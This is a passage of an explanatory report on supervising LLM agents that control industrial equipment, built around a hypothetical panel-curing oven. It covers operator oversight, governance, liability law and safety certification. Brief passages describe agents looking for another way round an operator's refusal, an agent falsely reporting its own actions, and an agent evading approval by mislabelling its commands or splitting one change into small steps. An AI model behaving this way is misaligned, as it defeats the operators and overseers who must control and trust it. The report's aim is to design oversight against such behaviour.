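An operator's refusal also has to remain in effect when the agent changes its request. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents look for another way to do the task after a person denies permission. If the operator refuses to lower the oven to 170 °C, the agent might propose 171 °C or a faster belt. The software should present the new proposal as a second attempt at something the operator has already refused.

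*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations have often led people to accept wrong predictions without checking them, but can reduce over-reliance when they are easy to understand. The Siemens heatmaps worked well, probably because they showed workers where to look. If an agent says only that a new resin needs longer to cure, workers have nothing to inspect. The agent's request would be more useful if it showed the current and proposed settings, the panels in the oven and the line of the data sheet that the agent relied on.

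*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends having people make their own judgement before they see the AI's, requiring them to give a reason whether they agree or disagree, and auditing a sample of approvals. Doing this for 200 proposals a day would exhaust reviewers, but it is feasible for a few important ones.

General warnings seem to help less. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help human supervisors remain aware of automation bias, the only psychological bias the law names, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a 2026 experiment, people sorted images of dark and light cells with help from a simulated AI. On the kind of image for which the AI's advice was wrong, people who had been warned made errors 32% of the time, compared with 35% for those who had not been warned and 4% for people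 without AI help. The warning appeared to help more in a later phase, when the error rates were 15% with a warning and 24% without one.

**Seeded test errors.** A plant cannot calculate its operators' catch rate, the share of dangerous proposals they reject, from ordinary records, because the ones they approve may go unnoticed. It could estimate the rate by inserting fake dangerous proposals, which the software would discard if an operator approved them. With two tests a week, or 104 a year, an operator who caught 78 would have an estimated catch rate of 75%, give or take about eight percentage points. Operators would also see a dangerous proposal, real or fake, about every two days instead of every five, which might keep them alert.

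Bainbridge thought it was a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting the system. Telling them immediately that a proposal was a test should reduce this problem, though some may start to assume that every strange proposal is a test. Using known errors in training sessions avoids that risk but reveals less about how operators perform on an ordinary night shift.

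**Alarm priorities.** *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested support for operators in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants were mostly chemical engineering students. In the hardest of three scenarios, where a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, the group whose system prioritized critical alarms made significantly fewer errors than the group whose system did not. In the two simpler scenarios, the error rates did not differ significantly.

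**Time to intervene.** Once the overheating oven in the earlier example passes 180 °C, an operator has three minutes to cut the power if the temperature is rising by 3 °C a minute, and 28 minutes if it is rising by half a degree a minute. An operator who needs 15 minutes to understand the situation can deal with the slow fault but not the fast one. Bainbridge thought failures lasting only seconds need an automatic response, but that operators can sometimes gain time in slower ones with a well-practised routine. The oven's operators could practise cutting the heater power, stopping the loading robot and keeping the belt moving. Doing this during a fault might spoil a batch, but it would give them time to find the cause.

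### Operators make mistakes too

An agent supervised by a tired operator may still be safer than a tired operator controlling the machine by hand. Suppose people ran the invented oven manually, made 200 adjustments a day and got 1 in 2,000 dangerously wrong. They would make about 37 dangerous changes a year, the same number that would get through if an operator caught only half of the agent's dangerous changes. If people made dangerous errors more often than 1 in 2,000 adjustments, the agent would be safer even with such poor supervision.

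Measured results give this argument some support. In Amazu and colleagues' experiment, another group had an AI system that detected faults early and listed recovery steps. In the two simpler scenarios, this group reacted and recovered faster than a group with the same alarms and on-screen procedures but no AI. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review, reports that doctors found more adenomas while using AI in multiple randomised trials. Some loss of unaided skill might be acceptable if the AI is almost always available.

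*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people reading X-rays, found that accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong, or by 9.6 among students. On the overall figures, the AI would have to be wrong about 74% of the time before it lowered average accuracy. But average accuracy counts every error equally, and for a plant one fire is worse than 100 soft panels.

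Agents can also reduce workload and exposure to danger. The ENEOS operators no longer have to adjust two valves every 15 minutes. An agent that spots a problem early might save someone from walking up to a hot oven to investigate. But a person still has to clear the belt if it jams, so the work that remains may be the most dangerous part of the job.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI helps most when operators are busiest. Bainbridge cites research in which people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. During the alarm flood in Amazu and colleagues' study, the AI did not significantly improve the outcome. A plant could test its own setup by giving operators the same simulated faults with and without the agent, including some the agent gets wrong.

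## Governance gaps: who decides, who records and who answers

Suppose the oven plant starts making much thicker panels in April. In June, the agent finds that recent panels came out soft and raises the oven from 180 to 185 °C. The command check accepts the value. The core of a thick panel overheats, the panel smokes at the exit, and a worker burns her hand pulling it off the belt. Six parties helped make that command possible, and each had a fair reason to think that someone else had checked it.

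### Six parties and one command

| Party | What it controlled | What it could reasonably assume |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The language model and its updates | The agent vendor would test the model for industrial use |
| Agent vendor | The prompt, the tools and the choice of model | The integrator would set limits to suit the oven |
| Equipment maker | The oven, its PLC and its safety system | Whoever changed the temperature would know what was in the oven |
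| System integrator | The connection to the oven and the command check | The plant had listed every product it would make |
| Plant owner | The products, the staff and permission to use the agent | The integrator had tested the whole system |
| Operator | Supervision during the shift | The command check would refuse a dangerous value |

The limits were right for the panels the plant made when the integrator installed the agent. Nobody tested a thick panel at 185 °C, because the integrator had finished its work by April and the plant thought the limits were the integrator's job.

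CISA and ASD's ACSC compare this arrangement to cloud computing, where supplier and customer share responsibility. They tell plant owners to agree with the AI manufacturer, the equipment supplier and any integrator on each party's role. *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), advice for medical companies from the Irish law firm Matheson, suggests asking who can change each safety-critical piece of software, who reviews how it performs, and who decides when a problem needs action. These questions would suit the oven too, but the plant also needed to ask who checks the limits when the product changes.

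Kuntz, who sells agents and so has an interest in this view, argues that the business using an agent is responsible for the agent's mistakes, because people chose its data, limits and tasks. This is largely right about prevention, since only the plant knew about the thick panels, but the law does not always make the plant pay.

### Nobody owns the agent's authority

Inside the plant, the IT department runs the agent's server, the production manager wants more panels, and a process engineer understands the resin. Each can approve part of the system without anyone deciding whether the agent should still be allowed to choose 185 °C.

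Kuntz recommends a named owner for every agent, and ASD's ACSC and its co-authors want company policies to state who owns the risk. Naming an owner does little unless that person can withdraw the agent's write access without the production manager's consent. The owner also needs to hear about new products before they reach the oven, and to have a deputy for nights and holidays. The process engineer is probably the best choice here. An operator should be able to stop the agent at any time, but should not have to decide during a busy shift whether to widen its limits.

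### AI tools that nobody approved

Krans and Idzikowski say that engineers and operators are already trying out AI tools on their own, often without clear rules about critical systems. They give no figures, so we don't know how common this is.

An AI tool can affect a machine without being connected to it. Suppose an engineer pastes the oven's PLC program into a public chatbot, asks it to simplify the fan logic, and loads the result. The new code might let the heaters run without moving air, like the faulty program described earlier. The plant's list of AI systems would not include the chatbot. The engineer would also have given an outside company the kind of engineering data that CISA and ASD's ACSC consider highly valuable to attackers.

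Some OT devices now have AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to demand details of these features from vendors and to keep an inventory of AI components and anything that relies on them.

A ban on chatbots would be hard to enforce because engineers can use them on their phones. An approved tool that keeps the plant's data private would give people less reason to hide what they do. Software can also check every night whether the program in each PLC matches the last approved version. This would detect the fan change whoever wrote it, but not a temperature that an operator got from a chatbot and typed in.

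### Updates that escape management of change

Management of change is the formal review a plant requires before anyone alters equipment, software or procedures. In the US, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) makes it compulsory for processes that involve large amounts of dangerous chemicals. OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* requires employers to address five points before a change:

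- its technical basis
- its effect on safety and health
- any changes to operating procedures
- how long the change will last
- who has to authorise it

The employer must also inform and train the affected workers before the process restarts. These requirements date from 1992, but they suit agents well. For example, asking how long a change will last could have caught the temporary belt-speed limit that the plant's engineers forgot to reverse in the earlier jam.

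The main difficulty is noticing that an agent has changed. Plant staff would see a new heater arrive, but a developer may be able to replace a model on its own servers without their noticing. An engineer may also edit a prompt as casually as an email. Adding "save energy where possible" could lower every temperature the oven agent chooses, even though its permissions stay the same.

OSHA exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification, so whether a new model version qualifies would depend on what the plant wrote in that specification. If it only requires the agent to read cure records and write temperatures between 170 and 185 °C, almost any model qualifies. If it also requires the agent to pass a set of recorded test cases, a new version does not qualify until it has passed them.

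The rule also implies a distinction between operating a process and changing it. An agent that adjusts the oven's temperature within approved limits is operating the process, but widening those limits or rewriting the PLC program changes it, whether a person or an agent does so. At a plant the rule covers, an agent that rewrote control logic in real time would appear to break the rule unless someone had addressed the five points before each rewrite.

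Many factories fall outside the rule. It applies to listed chemicals above set quantities and, with some exceptions, to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more of flammable gas or highly flammable liquid. Fuel that a plant burns only for its own use generally does not count, so even a gas-fired oven might not bring the panel plant under the rule. US employers also have a general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards, but that duty does not specify the five points. The plant could adopt them voluntarily. *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, a note from the US employment law firm Fisher Phillips, says that management of change has become important outside refineries and chemical plants too.

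Periodic reviews are too infrequent to catch model updates. OSHA requires covered plants to renew their hazard analysis at least every five years. If a developer updates its model four times a year, it could release 20 versions between two analyses.

A plant can instead list the events that trigger a review. For the oven agent, these would include a new model version, an edited prompt, a new or altered tool, and wider limits. A new resin, sensor or panel design should also trigger one, even though the agent stays the same. The vendor would have to announce updates in advance and keep the old version available while the plant tests the new one. If a security fix cannot wait, the plant could install it immediately and limit the agent to making recommendations until the tests are finished.

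Passing the tests is not a reason to loosen the other barriers. If a new version handles 200 recorded situations correctly, and those situations are typical, the plant can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1.5%. At 200 decisions a day, an error rate just under that would still mean nearly three mistakes a day.

### What a usable record contains

An oven's SCADA log might show only that an AI agent changed the setpoint to 185 °C at 14:02, not what information the agent had at the time. Running the agent again may not recover that information, because the agent may respond differently the second time. The plant therefore has to record the basis for each command when the agent gives it.

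| Part of the record | Entry for the June command |
|---|---|
| Time and identity | 14:02:10, oven agent |
| Versions | Model, prompt and tool list in use |
| Information received | Oven at 180 °C; last ten panels soft; nothing about panel thickness |
| Command | Raise the setpoint from 180 to 185 °C |
| Agent's stated reason | Recent panels need more heat |
| Check | Passed; limits last reviewed in January |
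| Approval | None required for this change |
| Result | PLC accepted 185 °C at 14:02:11; oven reached it at 14:20 |

The entries for information and for the check show two likely causes. The agent had no data on thickness, and the limits were set before the thick panels were introduced. The agent's stated reason would be a poor guide by itself, because an LLM's explanation is also generated text and may not reflect what led to the command. An agent can also report its own actions falsely, as in Joo and Kim's tests, so conventional software should write the record as it carries out the command. The software should also record the turns in which the agent does nothing.

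ASD's ACSC and its co-authors warn that such logs can become very large and repetitive. At the oven, 200 records a day of 400 kilobytes each would total about 29 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store. Finding the important entry is harder, especially if the agent, the command check and the PLC keep separate logs. A shared reference number for each command would let an investigator match entries across them.

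### Who pays under the contract

Foley & Lardner's *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions*, an analysis by a US law firm, uses four hypothetical cases to show what a manufacturer might lose:

- An agent misreads duplicated demand data and orders too much stock.
- An agent relies on outdated supplier data, cuts the safety stock too far, and the production line stops.
- An agent mistakes a data delay for a late shipment and pays for unnecessary air freight.
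- An agent reroutes temperature-sensitive goods through extreme temperatures, which damage them.

The manufacturer may recover little of its loss from the agent's vendor. Standard contracts usually cap the vendor's liability at the fees paid, often one year's subscription, and exclude consequential losses, which may include downtime and lost production. Suppose the oven agent costs €30,000 a year, and the June incident ruins €20,000 worth of panels and costs €100,000 in lost production. If the contract excludes the lost production, the manufacturer can recover at most €20,000 of its €120,000 loss. Without that exclusion, the cap would still limit the payment to €30,000.

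The plant would also have to show what went wrong. Foley & Lardner notes that the cause could be the model, the data, the configuration or a lack of oversight, and that the vendor, the data provider, the integrator and the plant's own IT team might all be involved. The firm recommends negotiating a realistic liability cap, exceptions to the exclusion, and access to the decision logs. A large manufacturer can probably get these terms more easily than a small one.

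### Who pays under EU product liability law

The injured worker never signed the vendor's contract. If the plant is in the EU, she may be able to claim under national laws based on the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The directive makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not careless, and it explicitly counts software as a product. The vendor cannot use a contract to limit what it owes her.

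The Directive helps the plant much less. Only natural persons can claim under it, and it excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes, so the plant would have to rely on its contract or other national law to recover the cost of its panels.

The worker still has to prove her injury, the defect and the link between them. The vendor might say nobody told it about thick panels, while she might argue that a safe agent would have checked the thickness before adding heat. A court would consider how people could be expected to use the agent and how the agent would interact with connected products. If the agent was defective, the plant's failure to update its limits would not reduce what the vendor owes her, although the vendor might be able to recover some of the money from the plant.

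**Updates.** A manufacturer can normally defend itself by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software under its control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Control includes the ability to supply updates. If a June update made the oven agent more likely to choose high temperatures, the vendor could not avoid liability by showing that the January version was safe. The developer of a defective model may also be liable, unless it proves that the defect resulted from the vendor's design or instructions. A product does not become defective just because a better version is released.

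**Agents built or altered by the plant.** The Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use, so a plant that builds its own oven agent could be liable as the agent's manufacturer. A plant may also be liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a vendor's agent without the vendor's approval, for instance by giving write access to an agent designed only to read data. Courts may have to decide whether this liability applies when the plant uses the modified agent only in its own factory.

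If the worker's claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and it will presume a defect if the defendant does not. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers and software providers. A plant's logs could therefore become evidence even if nobody has sued the plant. The worker normally has three years to sue after she knows about the injury, the defect and who is responsible, and her right to compensation generally expires ten years after the product went on the market. If the plant deletes its logs after 90 days, they would often be gone before she sues.

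Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised EU Product Liability Directive into national law. A correction in May 2026 clarified that it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December. An agent supplied earlier stays under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* says a later substantial modification or update may bring it under the new ones.

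About two months before the deadline, only Hungary and Croatia had finished putting the Directive into national law, and 13 of the 27 members had reported no significant progress, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). Germany published its law on 27 October. Matheson reported on 4 December that Ireland had not yet published a draft, although the responsible department said it would meet the deadline. In a country that misses the deadline, the worker's position would be less certain, because the Directive is addressed to governments and her claim depends on national law.

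### Registers, approvals and the right to switch AI off

An authority register lists what each agent may change, within what limits, who approved it and when the permission expires. The entry for the oven agent would have shown that its limits dated from January. Registers go out of date, so the plant should regularly compare the entries with the permissions in its software. It would be better still if the command check read the register directly, because expired permissions would then stop working automatically.

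An approval matrix sets out who must approve each kind of action. ASD's ACSC and its co-authors recommend sorting actions by their likely impact and how easily someone could undo them. They add that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval.

| Action at the oven | Possible harm | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Change the temperature within limits for a tested panel | Some poor panels | None in advance |
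| Change it for a panel the plant has not tested | Overheating or smoke | Operator and process engineer |
| Widen the command check's limits | Affects every later command | Agent's owner, after a review |
| Change an interlock or the safety system | Fire or injury | Not available to the agent; engineers use management of change |

This matrix would have held the June command until someone had considered the thick panels. It works only if the panel type comes from the production schedule, since an agent that classifies its own actions could label a thick panel as ordinary. The limits also have to cover total changes over time, or an agent could make five small changes without approval that together amount to a change requiring it.

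**Incident reporting.** OSHA requires covered plants to start investigating within 48 hours any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release of chemicals. Plants must keep the investigation report for five years, but the rule does not require them to send it to the agent's vendor. CISA and ASD's ACSC say vendors should tell customers when they find signs that an AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. If ten plants use the same agent, a problem found at one could help protect the other nine, but only if that plant reports it to the vendor and the vendor warns the others.

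Reporting every refused command would produce far too many reports, because a command check may refuse commands often, as it did in Joo and Kim's experiment. The oven plant might instead report any agent command that injured someone, damaged equipment, or got through the command check and was stopped only by an interlock or the safety system. Some companies will hesitate to write such reports because a court could later order them to hand the reports over.

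**Switching off AI features.** CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to specify in their contracts when AI features can be turned off, and to keep control of the switch. This right is of little use if switching off the AI also disables the oven's ordinary temperature control. Nor should the plant lose its warranty or technical support for using it. The plant needs to test the switch and decide what happens to the last setpoint, because turning off the agent in June would have left the oven at 185 °C.

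### Do agents need new rules?

The case for relying on existing safety management is strong. A review of the thick panels could have prevented the burn, and it would not have required a new theory of AI. ASD's ACSC and its co-authors also favour existing frameworks, partly because this keeps governance consistent. A separate AI committee could make matters worse if process engineers assumed it was managing the oven's limits.

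But the same agencies say that governance designed for people does not always work for autonomous agents. OSHA's rule, for instance, covers contractors who do maintenance or specialised work on or next to a dangerous process. It probably doesn't cover a developer in another country who updates a model, although the update could affect the process as much as a technician's work on site. Plant staff also cannot review the update if nobody tells them about it.

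Lawmakers disagree about how much new law AI needs. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) explains that the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, leaving much of the area to national law. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* reports that an Italian decree in force since 30 September 2026 lets courts presume that an AI system caused the harm unless the defendant shows otherwise. The decree also makes it a crime to endanger people by omitting required safeguards or human oversight from high-risk AI. In the UK, the Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on whether to treat software and AI as products, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

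These rules mostly deal with what happens after someone is harmed. The clearest case for a new preventive rule is one requiring vendors and model developers to announce significant updates and known faults before they affect a machine. A large manufacturer can put that duty in a contract, but a small plant may have to accept the vendor's standard terms. Plants can already name an owner, review limits and keep proper records without a new law.

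## Certification: why an agent is hard to approve for safety-related work

A named owner and good records help a plant manage its agent, but they do not show that the agent can be trusted to protect people. Engineers treat this as a question of functional safety, the part of physical safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. The basic standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). To certify a product, an independent assessor checks it against such a standard.

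An LLM agent would have great difficulty being certified for safety-related work. Most plants can avoid the problem by giving the agent no such work and certifying the equipment that protects people from its commands.

### What an assessor looks for

An assessor wants a defined function, known failure modes, a controlled development process, and evidence of how often the function will fail dangerously. The assessor can get all of these for the oven's safety instrumented system. Its function is to cut the heater power at 210 °C. It fails dangerously if the sensor reads too low or the heater switch welds shut. Its engineers wrote down the requirements, reviewed the design against them, and tested the result.

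They can calculate the failure rate from data on the parts. Suppose the parts together develop a dangerous, hidden fault once in 900,000 hours on average, and technicians test the system once a year. On average, a fault will have been there for half a year, or 4,380 hours, when they find it. The chance that the system is broken when the oven needs it is therefore about 4,380 ÷ 900,000, or 0.5%.

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. The standard measures a function that has to act no more than once a year by its chance of failing on demand, and one that acts more often by its hourly rate of dangerous failures.

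| SIL | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

At 0.5%, the oven's safety system is in the range for SIL 2. A command check that misses 1 dangerous command in 10 would fall just short of SIL 1.

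Software needs different evidence because it does not wear out. A mistake in a program is present from the start and causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes methods for specifying, writing and testing software, and the methods become stricter as the SIL rises. The assessor's confidence in the software comes largely from how the engineers developed it.

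An LLM agent gives the assessor little evidence to evaluate. The safety system reads a temperature, but the oven agent reads data sheets in any wording, so nobody can list all its inputs or all the ways it might misunderstand them. No engineer can trace a command back to a written requirement, and the agent's stated reason for the command cannot replace that link.

Variable output is a smaller obstacle to approval than it seems, because developers can usually reduce the randomness in a model's replies, and perhaps remove it. Even without randomness, a data sheet with one reworded sentence is a new input and might lead to a different command. Removing the randomness makes errors easier to reproduce, but not necessarily less common.

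Like agents, human operators read open-ended text, vary from day to day and have no SIL certificate, but plants don't rely on operators alone to prevent a fire. In a layer-of-protection analysis, engineers commonly assume that a trained operator fails to deal with an alarm about 1 time in 10. The comparison gives good reason to let an agent do some of an operator's work with the same protections in place, but little reason to let it replace them.

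### How long a test would have to run

An assessor who cannot rely on the development process can instead run the agent and count its failures. For SIL 3, the test would have to show that a function in frequent use has, at minimum, a rate below 1 dangerous failure in 10 million hours.

If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). To show with 95% confidence that an agent's failure rate is below the limit, a test without dangerous failures must be long enough that an agent at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing. This requires *λT* to be about 3, so for a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, *T* is about 30 million hours. That would take one machine running day and night about 3,400 years, or 1,000 machines 3.4 years.

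| SIL | Failure-free hours needed | On one machine | On 1,000 machines | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days | 30 |
| 2 | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months | 300 |
| 3 | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years | 3,000 |
| 4 | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years | 30,000 |

A single dangerous failure during the SIL 3 test would raise the requirement from 30 million hours to about 47 million. The calculation also rests on several assumptions:

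- The failure rate stays constant, and one failure does not make another more likely.
- The test conditions match those in later use. A thousand ovens curing the same resin reveal nothing about a new one.
- Someone notices every dangerous failure, including those that happened to hurt nobody.
- Every machine runs the same version of the agent throughout.

The last assumption is the hardest to meet. If the developer updates the model four times a year, each version runs for only about 2,190 hours per machine, so the vendor would need some 13,700 machines to collect 30 million hours before the next update. After a small change to a conventional program, engineers can see which lines changed and retest the functions that depend on them. Retraining can change a model's response to any input, so hours from the old version count only if someone can show that the behaviour in question has stayed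 the same. The vendor could freeze one version for years, but it would miss improvements, including better resistance to prompt injection.

The reinforcement learning controller at ENEOS Materials has run for four years, or about 35,000 hours, without a problem related to the model. By the same formula, this record supports only the conclusion, with 95% confidence, that such problems occur less than once in about 11,700 hours. That is too weak for SIL 1 by a factor of more than eight. ENEOS has never needed to claim SIL 1 for the controller, because the plant's alarms and interlocks remained active.

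Counting demands could be much quicker, since 3,000 staged tests might take only a few days, but it suits a temperature switch better than an LLM agent. Little besides temperature affects what the switch does. Anything the agent reads might affect what it does, so 3,000 tests with similar data sheets would provide little more evidence than one test.

Makers of conventional safety systems cannot run a test for 3,400 years either, but they can claim low failure rates because they have data on the parts and a design that engineers can inspect. Makers of LLM agents have neither, so they have to rely on testing.

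### Standards that are nearly ready

IEC 61508 is still in its second edition, from 2010. IEC lists a clarification on AI among the main changes in the third edition. IEC registered the final draft of Part 2 for formal approval in May 2026, and voting on Part 7 closed on 13 November. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

The draft sorts software, including AI, into technology classes. Engineers can assess class I with existing functional safety methods. Class II needs additional methods, and for class III no known set of methods is sufficient. According to the draft scope published by the British standards body BSI, Part 1 applies to class I, and to class II only in combination with the requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. A small model with a few numerical inputs might qualify for class II, but an LLM agent that reads free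 text looks much closer to class III.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is unfinished. It grew out of ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that describes risks and methods but sets no requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) gives the report's scope, which separates three uses of AI:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a camera system that stops a robot when it recognises a person
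- AI that controls equipment while conventional safety functions keep it safe
- AI that helps engineers design and develop safety functions

The new series covers the same uses. BSI says it applies to all types of AI unless it states otherwise, and that it includes specific details on machine learning. The second part gives guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, and the third gives examples. The third part was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's record of the project. The third edition of IEC 61508 could therefore appear before the series it depends on for class II is complete.

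ISO revised its standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the cell and the application in which it works. The new edition states the requirements for safety functions more explicitly, adds cybersecurity and incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share space with people. Under the new edition, a robot still needs conventional protection when an agent controls it. If the panel plant let its agent start the loading robot, opening the gate would still have to stop the robot.

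### The Machinery Regulation from January 2027

EU law requires an outside assessment for some machines. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. The German testing company TÜV NORD stresses in its *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* that there is no period in which manufacturers can choose between the old and new rules.

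The Regulation divides the products that need special assessment into two groups. Part A includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It also includes such systems when a manufacturer builds them into a machine, but the special assessment then covers only those systems, not the rest of the machine. Part B includes conventional logic units for safety functions and devices that detect people.

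Part A and Part B differ in who may approve the product. The *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) of the Machinery Expert Group, which advises the European Commission on these rules, confirm that Part A always requires a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. Manufacturers may approve their own Part B products if they fully apply harmonised standards (European standards that the Commission has formally recognised for this purpose) that cover all the relevant requirements. A self-evolving camera system that does the same job as a light curtain would therefore need a notified body, even though the light curtain's maker might be able to approve its own product.

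The Machinery Regulation puts a category with serious potential risk in Part A if, for example, it lacks harmonised standards or the methods for assessing its risks are uncertain. Both are true of AI safety functions today, so placing them in Part A is reasonable. If the standards mature, the Commission can move the category to Part B.

**What counts as self-evolving.** The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", and most machine learning models stop learning before they reach a customer. One reading is that a model with fixed parameters cannot evolve. In *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* (2025), the testing company Intertek prefers a reading based on capability, under which a model can count if its training enables it to adapt its behaviour during use, even if its parameters stay fixed. Intertek sells compliance services, so it benefits from a broad reading. But a narrow reading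 would, oddly, let a manufacturer avoid the notified body by freezing the parameters of a model that nobody can explain. An agent that changes its behaviour based on notes it keeps would be harder to exclude on either reading.

The oven agent is meant to produce good panels, so it has no safety function and does not need assessment by a notified body. If the manufacturer supplied the same model to detect overheating and cut the heater power to protect workers, it would be a Part A system and would need that assessment.

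The general requirements apply to machinery whether or not it is on the list. Neither connecting another device, even remotely, nor errors in the control logic may lead to a hazardous situation. A self-evolving machine that operates with some autonomy must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Its software-based safety systems must also allow data on safety-related decisions to be recorded, and the manufacturer or user must keep that data available for a year.

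A plant that adds an agent to an old oven has to determine whether this is a substantial modification, which would give the plant the manufacturer's responsibility for the oven's compliance. Under one test, a change is substantial if the oven's maker did not plan for it and it creates or increases a risk that requires new protective devices and changes to the safety controls. Adding the agent probably does not meet this test if the existing safety system already protects people at every temperature and speed the agent could choose.

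Manufacturers have had little help in preparing. As of April 2026, the Commission had not published its first decision recognising harmonised standards under the Regulation, according to the Machinery Expert Group. The consultancy IBF Solutions reports that on 5 November the group approved the first chapters of the official guide, including one on the safety of control systems. Industry associations had asked in a *Joint industry position* to delay the assessment rules on AI safety systems by at least 24 months. The EU amended the Regulation in July but did not grant that delay.

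### The AI Act after the 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed most of the overlap between the EU's AI Act and its Machinery Regulation. Without this amendment, the Act's strict requirements for high-risk AI systems would have applied to machines directly, alongside the Machinery Regulation. The Act still determines which AI systems in machinery are high-risk, but the requirements for them will be in the Machinery Regulation.

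Under the wording reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the Commission has to add health and safety requirements that reflect the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) gives data governance, technical documentation, human oversight and quality management as examples. The UK's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade wrote the memorandum because the changes affect Northern Ireland.

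| Date | What applies to AI in machinery |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment takes machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk requirements |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies, including notified-body assessment of self-evolving safety systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Latest date for the new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

For up to 18 months, notified bodies will assess AI safety systems under rules that do not yet contain the detailed AI requirements. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers may use recognised standards under the AI Act to show that they meet the AI requirements.

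AI in a machine is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the machine belongs to a category for which the law provides third-party assessment. Such a category counts even if the manufacturer can avoid the assessment by following harmonised standards. Curing ovens are not in any such category, so an ordinary oven agent is not high-risk.

It is unclear when an agent meets the first condition. Under the new definition, a component counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to an explanatory passage in the European Union's amendment, AI intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or automation has no safety function. But an agent that sets temperatures to save energy could burn someone if it failed, which seems to satisfy the second half of the definition. The UK Department for Business,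 Innovation, Science and Trade reads the amendment as excluding optimisation systems. The question could matter for plastics-moulding machines that workers load by hand, because these are on the list.

Supporters and critics disagree about what the amendment will do to safety. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) welcomes the end of double assessment and says it would save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the change concerning because AI increasingly does jobs that mechanical safeguards used to do, and workers can die if it fails.

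Both sides may overstate the immediate effect. The UK government believes that relatively few machines currently meet the high-risk conditions, so few manufacturers would have faced the full cost, and few workers depend on the protection yet. The law requires the Commission to keep the level of protection consistent with the AI Act, but whether workers lose any protection depends on requirements it has not yet adopted.

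### Certifying the AI component

A plant that wants to use AI near people has three main ways to get approval. The most ambitious is to certify the AI as a safety component.

The best argument for considering AI in safety functions is that it can detect dangers that conventional devices cannot. A light curtain at the robot cell stops the robot for a person, a panel or a falling glove. A camera with a trained model might stop it only for people, and might also recognise someone crouching behind a stack of panels where no beam passes. If assessors refused to consider AI, workers would not get that protection.

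A narrow function like this gives an assessor something definite to test. Suppose people enter the cell ten times a day, or once every 2.4 hours, and every missed person counts as a dangerous failure. To meet the limit for SIL 1, the camera may miss no more than about 1 entry in 42,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 125,000 varied recordings without a miss. A manufacturer could conceivably collect that many, but SIL 3 would require 12.5 million.

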